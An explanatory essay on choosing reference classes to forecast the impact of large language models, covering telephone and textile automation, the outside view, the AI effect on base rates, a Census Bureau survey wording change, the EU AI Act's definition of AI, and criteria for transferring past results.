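# Which past automation episodes should inform forecasts of the impact of large language models

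## Reference classes and the forecasts at stake

Reference class forecasting means estimating how a new case will turn out from the record of similar past cases. Governments use it to budget for roads and railways, and technology forecasters use it to predict how large language models (LLMs) will affect work, markets and public life. Their past cases are earlier episodes of automation, such as telephone exchanges, cash machines, credit scoring and search engines. People disagree about which of these resemble LLMs, and choosing different ones can reverse the predicted direction of an effect.

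Developers train an LLM to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in large bodies of text, then train it further to answer questions, write, code and use software tools. As of late 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. More than a billion people use AI. The models still make mistakes, and the methods for aligning and monitoring them are imperfect.

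Take one question: how much will LLMs change the number of paralegals in the United States within five years?

One set of past cases comes from the automation of telephone switching. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced human operators with mechanical switching in over half of the US network, city by city. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing to measure what happened to the young women who did the work. Their brief on the same research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, reports a swift and permanent fall of 50–80% in the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators. A forecaster who starts from this case would expect most paralegal jobs to disappear.

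In the other set of episodes, employment grew after automation. The economist James Bessen, in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, notes that nineteenth-century machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew because cloth became cheap and people bought far more of it. With 2% of the old labor in each yard, output had to rise fiftyfold just to keep employment level. By Bessen's account, the number of bank tellers had also grown since banks widely adopted cash machines. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2015) provides broader evidence, following detailed occupations from 1980 on. It finds that occupations that used computers grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of computer use, though partly at the expense of other occupations. Applied to paralegals, that rate would mean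 roughly 9% more of them after five years.

So the forecast could be anywhere from losing most of the occupation to adding a tenth to it. Bessen argues that complete automation of a job must reduce employment in it, while partial automation may raise it. Using this distinction to choose between the forecasts requires knowing whether LLMs will do all of a paralegal's job or only most of it within five years, which is close to what the forecaster wanted to find out.

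### The outside view

The argument for forecasting from past cases goes back to Kahneman and Tversky (1977). *Intuitive Prediction* distinguishes singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information is how novels sell. People rely on singular information even when it is thin and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it. This error is worst in planning. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, late delivery or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial. Ten independent hazards of 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take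 instead of imagining how the plan might fail. Later writers call looking at similar projects the outside view, and imagining the plan in detail the inside view.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

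Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure: choose a class of past projects, compile the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British roads, the class was 172 completed projects. Of these, 40% had overrun their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%. A ministry that will accept a one-in-five risk of overrun therefore adds 32% to the estimate, budgeting £132 million for a road estimated at £100 million. In 2004, consultants applied the rail figures to a proposed Edinburgh tram line, for which the promoters had budgeted about £320 million, including allowances. The consultants estimated that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

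Placing the new case need not mean ignoring what is special about it. Kahneman and Tversky wanted the forecast to fall between the class average and the forecaster's own impression, and nearer to the average the less predictable the outcome. As a formula:

$$\text{forecast} = m + \rho\,(x - m)$$

Here $m$ is the class average, $x$ is the impression, and $\rho$ runs from 0 (the impression carries no information) to 1 (perfect foresight). Suppose someone who has studied paralegal work closely expects a 30% fall, and take $\rho$ as 0.3 for illustration. With the telephone cities as the class and $m$ at −65%, the forecast is about −55%. With Bessen's occupations and $m$ at +9%, it is about −3%. Changing the class therefore moves the forecast by 52 points, even though the expert's impression is the same. The method corrects overconfidence about the case by giving most of the weight to the class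 average, which is fine for roads because few people dispute what counts as a road.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. The British guidance already shows this weakness, since its suggested addition for IT projects ranges from 10% to 200% with no probability distribution behind it. Kahneman and Tversky went further and called some problems essentially unique, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Their partial solution was to change the unit of comparison. Two unrelated products can be compared by the percentage each ran over its development budget, even though their costs are hard to compare directly.

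### One event, many classes

John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many reference classes. The estimated chance that a fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will reach eighty depends on whether he is classed as a smoker or as a runner. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rule doesn't settle the choice when there are good figures for smokers and for runners but none for smokers who run. Forecasters of the impact of LLMs have the same problem. There are figures for office occupations that took up computers, and for an occupation that a machine all but eliminated, but hardly any for office occupations facing a machine that they might take up or that might all but eliminate them.

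The rules of probability don't determine which reference class to use, because they only govern how probabilities combine. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that giving up on frequencies doesn't avoid the problem, since versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability each face their own form of it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for any single case. This helps a lender scoring a million applicants, but it mostly doesn't help someone forecasting the impact of LLMs. Even predictions for hundreds of occupations would all depend on the same technology, so they would tend to go wrong together.

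A forecaster can explain how a reference class was chosen. An analogy is a single case chosen because it resembles the new one, while a reference class is a set of cases chosen by a rule that someone else could apply to get the same list. Dynomight's *Historical analogies for large language models* offers thirteen analogies, including the Segway, which was expected to transform walking but ended up being used by tourists and mall cops. These analogies help forecasters imagine possible outcomes, but they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics came closer to using a reference class in 2022, when it took occupations that commentators had named as threatened by automation and compared their growth with that of the decade before. The commentators' list may be poor, but the bureau did not choose occupations based on how they had turned out.

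By this standard, the two sets of cases for paralegals look rather different. Bessen's weavers and tellers are two analogies, striking because they run against expectation. The occupations since 1980 are a proper class. The telephone cities are also a class, with a clear rule and many members, but every member involves the same occupation, machine and company. They are an excellent guide to switchboards but amount to only one very well measured analogy for paralegals.

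### The dispute over the term

The same difficulty led to a long argument on internet forums about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) told the economist Robin Hanson that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from one distribution, and that people tend to pick analogies after deciding on the result. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such condition on the data.

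Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gave the problem its usual name, "reference class tennis". The dispute was over how to classify the arrival of AI that improves itself. One forum member had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with the great accelerations of growth (brains, humans, farming, industry) and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have classed it with the origin of life and the origin of human design, where the main lesson is not to expect business as usual. Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that the right class was obvious. Yudkowsky argued that forecasts about students' homework are different, because the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. In the comments, Hanson objected to the charge of wanting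 to end the conversation. Hanson argued that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that the debate should be about how well grounded each side's abstractions are and how they have performed before.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) objected to the term itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people use "outside view" for at least eight things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. People had called one well-known model of AI timelines both an "outside" and an "inside" view. Kokotajlo's impression was that perhaps a fifth of uses involved a reference class, while the rest benefited from the good reputation of reference classes without using one. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method. One reviewer on the forum found this too absolute, since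 people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and thought it enough to ask speakers what they mean. The reviewer's advice seems sufficient, provided that people then use "outside view" only for a forecast from the record of similar cases.

The available evidence still suggests that forecasters do better with comparisons than without them. In the Good Judgment Project, which won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training of an hour or less that covered base rates and comparison classes. In each of four years, the trained volunteers scored between 6% and 12% better than the untrained on the standard accuracy measure. Trained volunteers who reported using a comparison class also did better than those who reported using none of the taught principles. This is decent evidence, but the training taught other things as well.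 AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also notes that the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and nobody ran the experiment on five-year forecasts of a new technology.

Disagreements over which reference class to use can also be informative. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected classes for the risk that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070, from new species to defective products, and got starting probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it shows that anyone who reaches a high number has to rely on the comparison with what humans did to other animals, which others can then dispute. Likewise, a forecast of collapse for paralegals relies on cases where the machine took over the whole job.

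### The outcomes to forecast

"The impact of LLMs" is too vague to forecast from a single reference class. A past technology may have spread the way LLMs are spreading without affecting what people believe, so each outcome needs its own class. Each outcome also needs its own measure, preferably a share or a rate, because percentages can be compared across technologies that otherwise have little in common. Kahneman and Tversky gave the same reason for expressing cost overruns as percentages.

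| Outcome | Measurable form |
|---|---|
| Individual take-up | Share of adults who use an LLM in a given week, and the share of their working hours in which they use it |
| Take-up by institutions | Share of firms, public agencies, schools or courts that use an LLM in regular work, leaving out those that have only run a trial |
| Employment | Percentage change over five years in the number of people working in a named occupation, minus the change in total employment |
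| Market concentration | Combined revenue share of the four largest suppliers, or the sum of all suppliers' squared percentage shares (10,000 for a monopoly) |
| Chains of machine error | Incidents per year in which one system's mistaken output sets off mistaken actions by others before a person steps in, and the loss per incident |
| Effects on attention and opinion | Minutes per day that people spend with the system, and the difference in stated views between people randomly assigned to use it and people who are not |
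| Unequal treatment | Gap in approval or error rates between groups whose members have the same relevant record |

Flyvbjerg's second step, compiling the distribution, is much easier for some rows than for others. Statistical offices have counted workers by occupation for decades, but the records on chains of machine error are limited to scattered accident investigations, so a forecaster will often have to rely on analogies. Every row requires care in choosing cases, because the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a technique "AI" once it works, can leave successful systems off the list. The forecaster also has to check whether the conditions of each remaining case match those of LLMs.

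## How the changing meaning of "AI" alters the base rate

Anyone who builds a reference class by collecting past cases of "AI" will miss systems that people stopped calling AI once they worked, a pattern known as the AI effect. Companies, statisticians and lawmakers have meanwhile extended the label to other cases.

AI researchers have long complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more, a remark usually credited to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the programs that worked and left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system does something, they call it just computation. Chess is the standard example. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion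 Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that it had searched through moves by brute force and understood nothing. Reading printed text and recognising speech also went from being central research problems to ordinary engineering.

Some philosophers think this reclassification is often correct, because Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. They may well be right about intelligence, but this doesn't help a forecaster, because a system's effect on jobs or prices doesn't depend on whether it deserves to be called AI. Fashion also affects which systems get the label. Researchers avoided the term during the "AI winters", when the field had a poor reputation, and marketing departments now use it freely.

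### Successes that lose the name

Suppose developers deploy ten systems that people call AI, of which six succeed and four fail. Twenty years later, four of the six successes have become so ordinary that people call them spam filters, route planners, cheque readers and dictation software instead of AI. A forecaster who then looks up the record of "AI" finds only the other six systems, two of which succeeded, so the success rate appears to be 2 in 6 when it was actually 6 in 10.

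In general, if $s$ is the true success rate and $d$ is the share of successes that lose the name, then

$$\text{apparent rate} = \frac{s(1-d)}{1-sd}$$

If the true success rate $s$ is 0.6 and the share $d$ of successes that are no longer called AI is two-thirds, the apparent success rate is 33%, as in the example. If $d$ is nine-tenths, the apparent rate falls to 13%. A forecaster who knew $d$ could calculate the true rate from the apparent one, but nobody seems to have measured $d$.

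The share of successful systems that people no longer call AI probably also grows with time, since people need years to get used to a technology. This would create a false trend. Suppose 60% of systems succeeded in both the 1980s and the 2010s, but 90% of the older successes and 30% of the newer ones are no longer called AI, while all the failures still are. The apparent success rate would rise from 13% to 51% although the actual rate had not changed, and a forecaster might conclude that AI had recently started to work.

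The missing systems are also the ones that most people used. A list without them will tend to understate automation's effects on employment or market concentration. It will also understate harms, because a system that hardly anyone uses can't cause many accidents. The AI effect therefore mostly biases forecasts towards small effects, and not always towards pessimism about the technology.

### Old methods that gain the name

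People also apply the label to older methods. Statisticians used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of known facts, decades before software companies began selling it as machine learning.

Business surveys now count a good deal of older technology as AI. The main European survey of firms, coordinated by the EU's statistical office, classes a firm as an AI user if it uses any of eight technologies (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*). These include text generators, but also text mining, speech recognition and workflow automation software, some of which firms were using long before chatbots. In the United States, a November 2025 survey of business executives asked about both AI and LLMs (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). About 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, and about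 54% at firms that used LLMs. On those figures, nearly a third of the people at "AI-using" firms worked at firms that didn't use LLMs.

Suppose that, of the six systems still called AI, the two successes each took five years to spread through their industries. Someone then relabels four old statistical systems as AI. All four succeeded, but each took twenty years to spread, partly because banks and insurers had to satisfy regulators. The list again contains ten systems and six successes, so the success rate is back at 6 in 10, which happens to be the true figure. But the average time to spread has risen from five years to fifteen. A forecaster who checked only the success rate would think the list was sound and predict that LLMs will spread slowly and under close supervision.

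### A change of wording at the Census Bureau

A change of definition can also break a data series that forecasters already use. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers. From September 2023 it asked them whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to Allen, the bureau worded the question cautiously to capture significant use. For much of the next two years, only 5% to 7% of firms said yes, while in surveys of workers about 35% to 40% said they used AI on the job.

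In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that reported use had climbed to about 10% under the old question and rose to 17% as soon as the new one came in. The jump occurred because firms could now report using AI in marketing, administration and finance, which many had left out before, not because they suddenly adopted it.

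Anyone who joins the two series without noticing the change in wording gets a false growth rate. Allen puts growth under the old wording at 68% in the year to September 2025, a rise of 3.9 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 5.7% of firms to 9.6%. Joining the old figure for September 2024 to the new one for November 2025 gives a rise from 5.7% to 17% in fourteen months, or about 155% a year, and shortens the apparent doubling time from sixteen months to nine.

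Starting from 17% in November 2025, the spliced rate predicts about 27% by May 2026, and the rate under the old wording predicts about 22%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the actual range from December to May as 17% to 20%, so the spliced prediction was at least seven points too high and the other at least two.

Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 joins the two series tolerably well for the total but badly for individual sectors. By Allen's figures, the jump between the series was 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) and 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points). Manufacturers may use AI in their offices more than on the production line, so the old question would have missed more of their use. Applying the average correction to manufacturing would still leave an apparent boom that was partly an effect of the wording.

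#### The comparison with Europe

Europe's survey allows a rough estimate of how much the old American question missed, because it asks firms whether they use AI for any business purpose and then for which ones. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI for some purpose, five times the 4% that used it in production. Among the firms that used AI, 35% used it for marketing or sales, 31% for organising the business and 21% for production.

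In the same months, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, more than in any European country surveyed except Sweden and Austria. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production has a correlation of 0.86 with the share using it for any purpose. Bick and colleagues used this relation to project that 34% of American firms were using AI for any purpose.

The bureau's new question, which also asks about any purpose, found 17%, half of the 34%. The real gap is wider because the 34% is for early 2025 and the 17% is for November. Applying the same projection to the 10% that the old question had reached by October gives 45%.

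The St. Louis Fed economists offer several reasons for the gap. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the American figures hardly changes the result. The form of the question probably matters more. A manager who reads a list of eight technologies may recognise one that they would not think of if asked only about "AI". The Census Bureau found higher use in two supplements that asked about detailed lists. The European survey also asks about current use rather than use in the past two weeks, and it goes to the person in charge of computing. The choice of respondent can't explain everything, because the executive survey that found 78% for the United States found 65% for Germany, where the European survey found 26% despite its well-informed respondents.

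The projection may also be too high. It assumes that American firms spread AI across their departments in the same proportions as European firms, which nobody has tested directly. The supplements support the economists' view that the new question still misses some AI use, but they don't show that it misses half of it.

The figures below all describe "AI adoption" within about a year of one another.

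| Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% of firms |
| US firms, November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17% of firms |
| EU firms, early 2025 | AI in production | 4% of firms |
| EU firms, early 2025 | Any of eight technologies, any purpose | 20% of firms |
| US executives, November 2025 | AI at the firm, weighted by employment | 78% of the labor force |
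| US workers, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% of workers |

Weighting accounts for some of the spread, because large firms use AI more and employ most people. But without weights, the executives' figure falls only from 78% to 69%.

The European series also has a break, though a smaller one. In 2025 its compilers expanded the list of technologies counted as AI to include programs that generate pictures, video and sound, so a firm that used only an image generator counted as a user in 2025 but not in 2024. Reported use in the EU rose from 14% to 20% between those years, and some of the rise may come from the longer list.

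#### What researchers made of the old figure

The low American figure, 5% of firms, mattered because it seemed to support the disputed view that AI is a "normal technology" that organisations will take decades to absorb. The St. Louis Fed economists write that "several early papers" read the figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but they don't name them. *Mind the Gap* cites three papers for the low rate among firms relative to workers: Bonney and colleagues (2024), McElheran and colleagues (2024), and an earlier paper by the same economists. A paper can report that gap without concluding that AI was spreading slowly, so the citation isn't enough evidence to attribute that conclusion to these three.

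The economists now consider the disconnect between workers and firms "mostly illusory". That seems right about the share of firms using AI at all. But believers in slow diffusion are more concerned with how quickly firms are reorganising their work around AI, which a yes-or-no question can't measure under either wording.

### Logistic regression and the AI Act

The European Union has had to define AI in law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for certain "AI systems" and separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Lenders wanted to know whether this definition covers logistic regression, the standard method of credit scoring.

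Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported on February 5 that a dispute between European Commission departments over the definition had delayed the guidelines explaining it. The Commission published the guidelines the next day and issued a formal version in July. The paragraph on regression has the same wording in the February text (European Commission, 2025) and the July text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025).

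That paragraph excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that logistic regression itself falls outside the Act, or that only software that helps to compute regressions does, in which case a regression that scores borrowers stays inside. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) said the exclusion could have a large impact, since lenders and insurers often use regression to assess risk.

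The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued for the narrower exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It relied on a later paragraph, in which the Commission explains that the excluded systems adjust themselves to compute faster and do not adjust their "decision making models". In the group's view, a regression used to decide who receives a benefit is covered because it does involve adjusting a decision-making model.

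The group also argued that the guidelines contradict the Act. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes AI from "basic data processing" by its capacity for "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the group considers any one of these enough. The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but maintains that they don't go beyond basic data processing. Shrishak (2025) repeats both arguments more briefly in *EU's AI Act*. Shrishak is a fellow of the same organisation, so the article adds no independent support.

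The charge of contradiction is a good one, and other parts of the guidelines strengthen it. The Commission describes basic data processing there as following fixed instructions, with no learning at any stage. It counts supervised learning as an AI technique and describes it as learning from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A lender who fits a logistic regression to past borrowers, each labelled as having repaid or defaulted, is using supervised learning.

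In explaining the exclusion, the Commission suggests that one indication that a system is only basic data processing is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This writes the AI effect into official guidance. The Irish group called the reasoning bizarre and said that length of use should be irrelevant. If regulators relied on this indication, a method could stop counting legally as AI once people had used it for long enough, and forecasters who used the legal category would keep losing the systems with the longest records.

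The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's later *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, has not settled it either. It classifies systems by purpose. An AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. One example is a score built from payment behaviour and income to support a mortgage decision, which describes a conventional scorecard quite well. But the passages on credit never mention logistic regression, and they refer to the earlier guidelines for what counts as an AI system. A regression scorecard is therefore high-risk if it is an AI system, which is still in dispute.

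Lenders will have to wait some time for an answer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the rules for this group of high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Council of the EU gave the changes final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Two banks might score the same applicants for the same loans, one with logistic regression and the other with a newer machine-learning method, with the same risk of unfair refusal. If the exclusion is read broadly, it covers logistic regression, and only the second bank uses AI. A forecaster who used the law's category as a reference class for unequal treatment would then leave out most of the history of automated lending, including the part with the longest records. On the narrower reading, the forecaster would include that history,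 and it might outweigh everything else on the list, even though lending itself had not changed.

### Narrow definitions in forecasting questions

People who write questions for forecasting tournaments avoid having to decide whether something "is AI" by asking about observable events. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. In its imagined test, three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The machine reaches parity if it outscores at least two of the students.

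This protects the question from the AI effect. A machine that passed would count even if everyone considered such machines ordinary software. But the answer covers only the event described. A machine could beat the students on an exam and leave the number of paralegals unchanged for years, if courts required a person's signature on every document. Software could also replace many paralegals without passing a physics exam. A probability for "parity" therefore can't be used as the probability of any outcome that the question doesn't mention.

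A precisely worded forecasting question also fails if its source changes. Suppose someone had asked in 2024 what share of American firms would report using AI in the Census Bureau's survey at the end of 2025. A forecaster who extrapolated the old series perfectly would have answered a little over 10%, but the published figure, which came from a reworded survey question, was about 18%. Careful question writers state what happens if the bureau changes its wording. For example, they might cancel the forecasting question or use the last figure collected under the old wording.

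### Building the class without the label

The remedy is to define the reference class by what the systems did and the conditions in which people used them. For paralegals, the rule might be to include software that organisations bought to do part of the work of trained office staff, where the staff could check the output before anyone acted on it. This would include a logistic regression that recommended whether to grant a loan and the programs that lawyers use to search documents for evidence, but not chess computers, even if their makers thought them intelligent. The forecaster writes down the rule, searches for every deployment between two dates that fits it, including abandoned ones, and only then looks at how they turned out. In the invented example, this restores the four successes that are no longer called AI. The four old statistical systems are included only if they did the same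 kind of work under the same conditions.

Bick and colleagues modelled their survey question about whether workers used generative AI for their job on one that the US government had asked about computers every few years between 1984 and 2003. A forecaster can therefore compare the spread of the two technologies on nearly the same measure, without deciding whether both deserve the same name.

Searching by function instead of by the label "AI" may err in the other direction and overstate the success rate, because failures leave fewer records than successes. If two of the four failures in the invented example left no record, the forecaster would find six successes among eight systems, a rate of 75% instead of 60%. Many existing statistics also rely on the label, and no one can go back to 2023 and ask firms the question that the Census Bureau adopted in 2025.

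Functions can also be broad or narrow, so John Venn's problem of many possible classes recurs in a milder form. "Checking contracts" and "handling documents" both describe what an LLM does for a law firm, but they lead to different lists of past systems. The same LLM may also write software, while most earlier systems did one job. A separate class for each function would miss any effect of one system doing them all. The rule for paralegals is also based on the assumption that it matters whether staff can check the output. A forecaster needs a reason to choose that condition over the many others that a past deployment might share with LLMs.

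## Criteria for judging whether a past deployment transfers

A condition of a past deployment matters to a forecast if changing it would have changed the outcome. The make of a bank's computers probably had no effect on how many loan officers the bank employed, but a law requiring an officer to sign every loan would have had a large effect. The relation between a past deployment's conditions and its outcome transfers if a forecaster can expect it to hold for LLMs too. Six conditions affect most of the outcomes people want to forecast, so there are six tests, each comparing one condition in the past case with the same condition for LLMs. The tests draw on research on historical analogies and statistical work on applying one population's results to another.

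### Breaking a comparison into parts

People have compared generative AI with the printing press, electricity and steam power. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) calls these "gestalt analogies" because they convey how large a change might be without specifying which property the two technologies share. Someone who calls LLMs a new printing press might mean that they spread text more widely, that they weaken established authorities, or just that culture will change quickly, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

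Qadri and colleagues compare technologies by their site, governing logic and technical mechanism. The site is the activity in which people use the technology, such as looking for information. The governing logic is the principle by which it organises its material, and the technical mechanism is the physical or computational process that carries this out. A library's card catalogue and a search engine share a site and a logic, since both point people to sources, but their mechanisms differ. An LLM is used at the same site but has a different logic, because it generates an answer.

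Where a technology is deployed matters because it can have quite different effects in different activities. The telegraph, for example, gives forecasters two separate cases. In news, it shortened the time between an event and its report and encouraged brief, factual dispatches. In commodity markets, it reorganised trading and gave rise to modern financial speculation.

Qadri and colleagues also separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Printing ended the errors scribes made when copying by hand, a structural consequence of its ability to produce thousands of identical copies of a text. Its contribution to the break-up of the Catholic Church was contingent, because it depended on reformers translating religious texts into everyday languages and on local princes protecting the reformers. A structural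 consequence should recur wherever the mechanism does, while a contingent one also needs similar institutions. An LLM can draft a contract in seconds because of how it works, but whether law firms then employ fewer paralegals depends on the demand for contracts and on what courts require.

Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between structural and contingent consequences is open to dispute. They treat the opacity of LLMs as structural, then ask whether it might result from developers' decisions not to publish training data or invest in tools for inspecting models. They designed the framework for governing cultural effects and haven't tested it on forecasts. When in doubt, a forecaster should treat a consequence as contingent, since that requires more of the past conditions to match.

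### Reweighting a past result

Statisticians have a more exact account of transfer. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out to state the assumptions that would permit generalising a result. They observe that researchers rarely state these assumptions and usually list "threats" to generalisation instead.

In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles effects and average them using New York's ages. Leaving out the term for the treatment, which a forecaster can do when the machine is available in both cases, the formula is

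$$P^*(y) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P^*(z)$$

$y$ is the outcome, such as an organisation regularly using the machine for a task, and $z$ is a condition that affects the outcome, such as whether errors in the task have minor or serious consequences. $P(y \mid z)$ is the probability of the outcome under each condition in the past case. The asterisk marks the new population, so $P^*(z)$ is the share of LLM tasks under each condition. $\sum_z$ is the sum over all the conditions, and $P^*(y)$ is the forecast.

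Suppose organisations adopted an earlier machine in 60% of the tasks where errors were cheap and 10% of those where errors were costly. If 20% of the earlier machine's tasks had cheap errors and 80% had costly ones, overall adoption was

$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 20\%$$

If 70% of LLM tasks have cheap errors and 30% have costly ones, the forecast is

$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

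A forecaster who copied the old figure of 20% would have predicted less than half of this, even though organisations treated each kind of task exactly the same way.

The calculation assumes that $P(y \mid z)$ is unchanged: organisations adopt LLMs in 60% of cheap-error tasks and 10% of costly-error tasks, as they did with the earlier machine. This assumption can fail if $z$ is a proxy for another factor. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which has no effect on the treatment but is correlated with age. Two people with equal language skills in the two cities may differ in age, and so respond differently. In the adoption example, suppose adoption actually depended on whether staff could check the output quickly. Organisations adopted the earlier machine in 80% of quickly checked tasks and in none of the others, and staff could quickly check three-quarters of the cheap-error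 tasks and an eighth of the costly-error ones. These figures give the same adoption rates of 60% and 10%. But if staff can quickly check only half of the cheap-error tasks that LLMs do, adoption in those tasks is 40%, and the overall forecast falls from 45% to 31%.

The technology may also change $z$. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a drug that acts on a disease partly by changing a biological marker, such as cholesterol. Researchers then need to know the level of the marker after treatment. Similarly, firms that buy LLMs may add automatic tests or a review stage, so that errors do less harm. If this raises the share of tasks where errors do little harm from 70% to 85%, the forecast rises to 52.5%. A forecaster who measured the share before the firms reorganised would have missed this increase.

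The formula does not help with a condition that has never occurred. If no earlier machine worked unsupervised for a day, for example, there is no past adoption rate for such work.

Pearl and Bareinboim record these judgements in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add a square wherever the two populations might differ in what determines a variable. Leaving out a square means assuming that the variable is determined the same way in both. If every variable has a square, results from one population can't be used in the other. The six tests are an informal way of deciding where to put the squares.

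### The six tests

Social scientists have a standard list of what can differ between a study and the place where someone wants to apply its findings. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, lists persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. The first two tests below cover outcomes, persons and settings. The other four cover the treatment, which here is the machine, because machines can differ in many ways.

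| Test | What the forecaster checks | A sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Whether the history records the thing to be forecast | The records count sales or sign-ups, but the forecast is about jobs |
| Same adopter and rules | Who decided to use the system, and under what law | One regulated company chose the old system, while any employee can start using an LLM |
| Same range of use | Whether the system did one task or many, and what it cost to redirect it | Each new task required new equipment or a new program |
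| Same error conditions | What a mistake cost, and how easily people caught it | Users noticed the old system's mistakes at once, but an LLM's can go unseen for weeks |
| Same feedback | What developers optimised the system for, and how people adapted to it | People had no reason to change their behaviour to suit the old system |
| Similar pace of improvement | How much the system's abilities and price changed over the period | The old system did much the same things at the end as at the start |

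The forecaster marks each test as a match, partial match or mismatch. A partial match means the condition holds for only some uses of LLMs or only part of the period.

#### Same outcome

A history can supply a base rate only for something it records. Among the technologies that *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares, electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to product, while computing and AI each took six. The time from product to standard stayed at about four years. These figures are useful for forecasting when a new invention will go on sale, but they are little help in forecasting the share of firms that will use LLMs in 2030, because a product can be on sale for decades before most firms buy it. The paper's Census Bureau figures, which show that the share of firms using AI had risen from 17% to 24% by October 2026, are more relevant to that forecast.

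According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), scholars who expect slow change similarly consider the number of sign-ups for a piece of software a misleading comparison, and think forecasters should look at how deeply an economy has absorbed the technology. That is right for forecasts of productivity, but sign-ups are a good measure for forecasting individual take-up.

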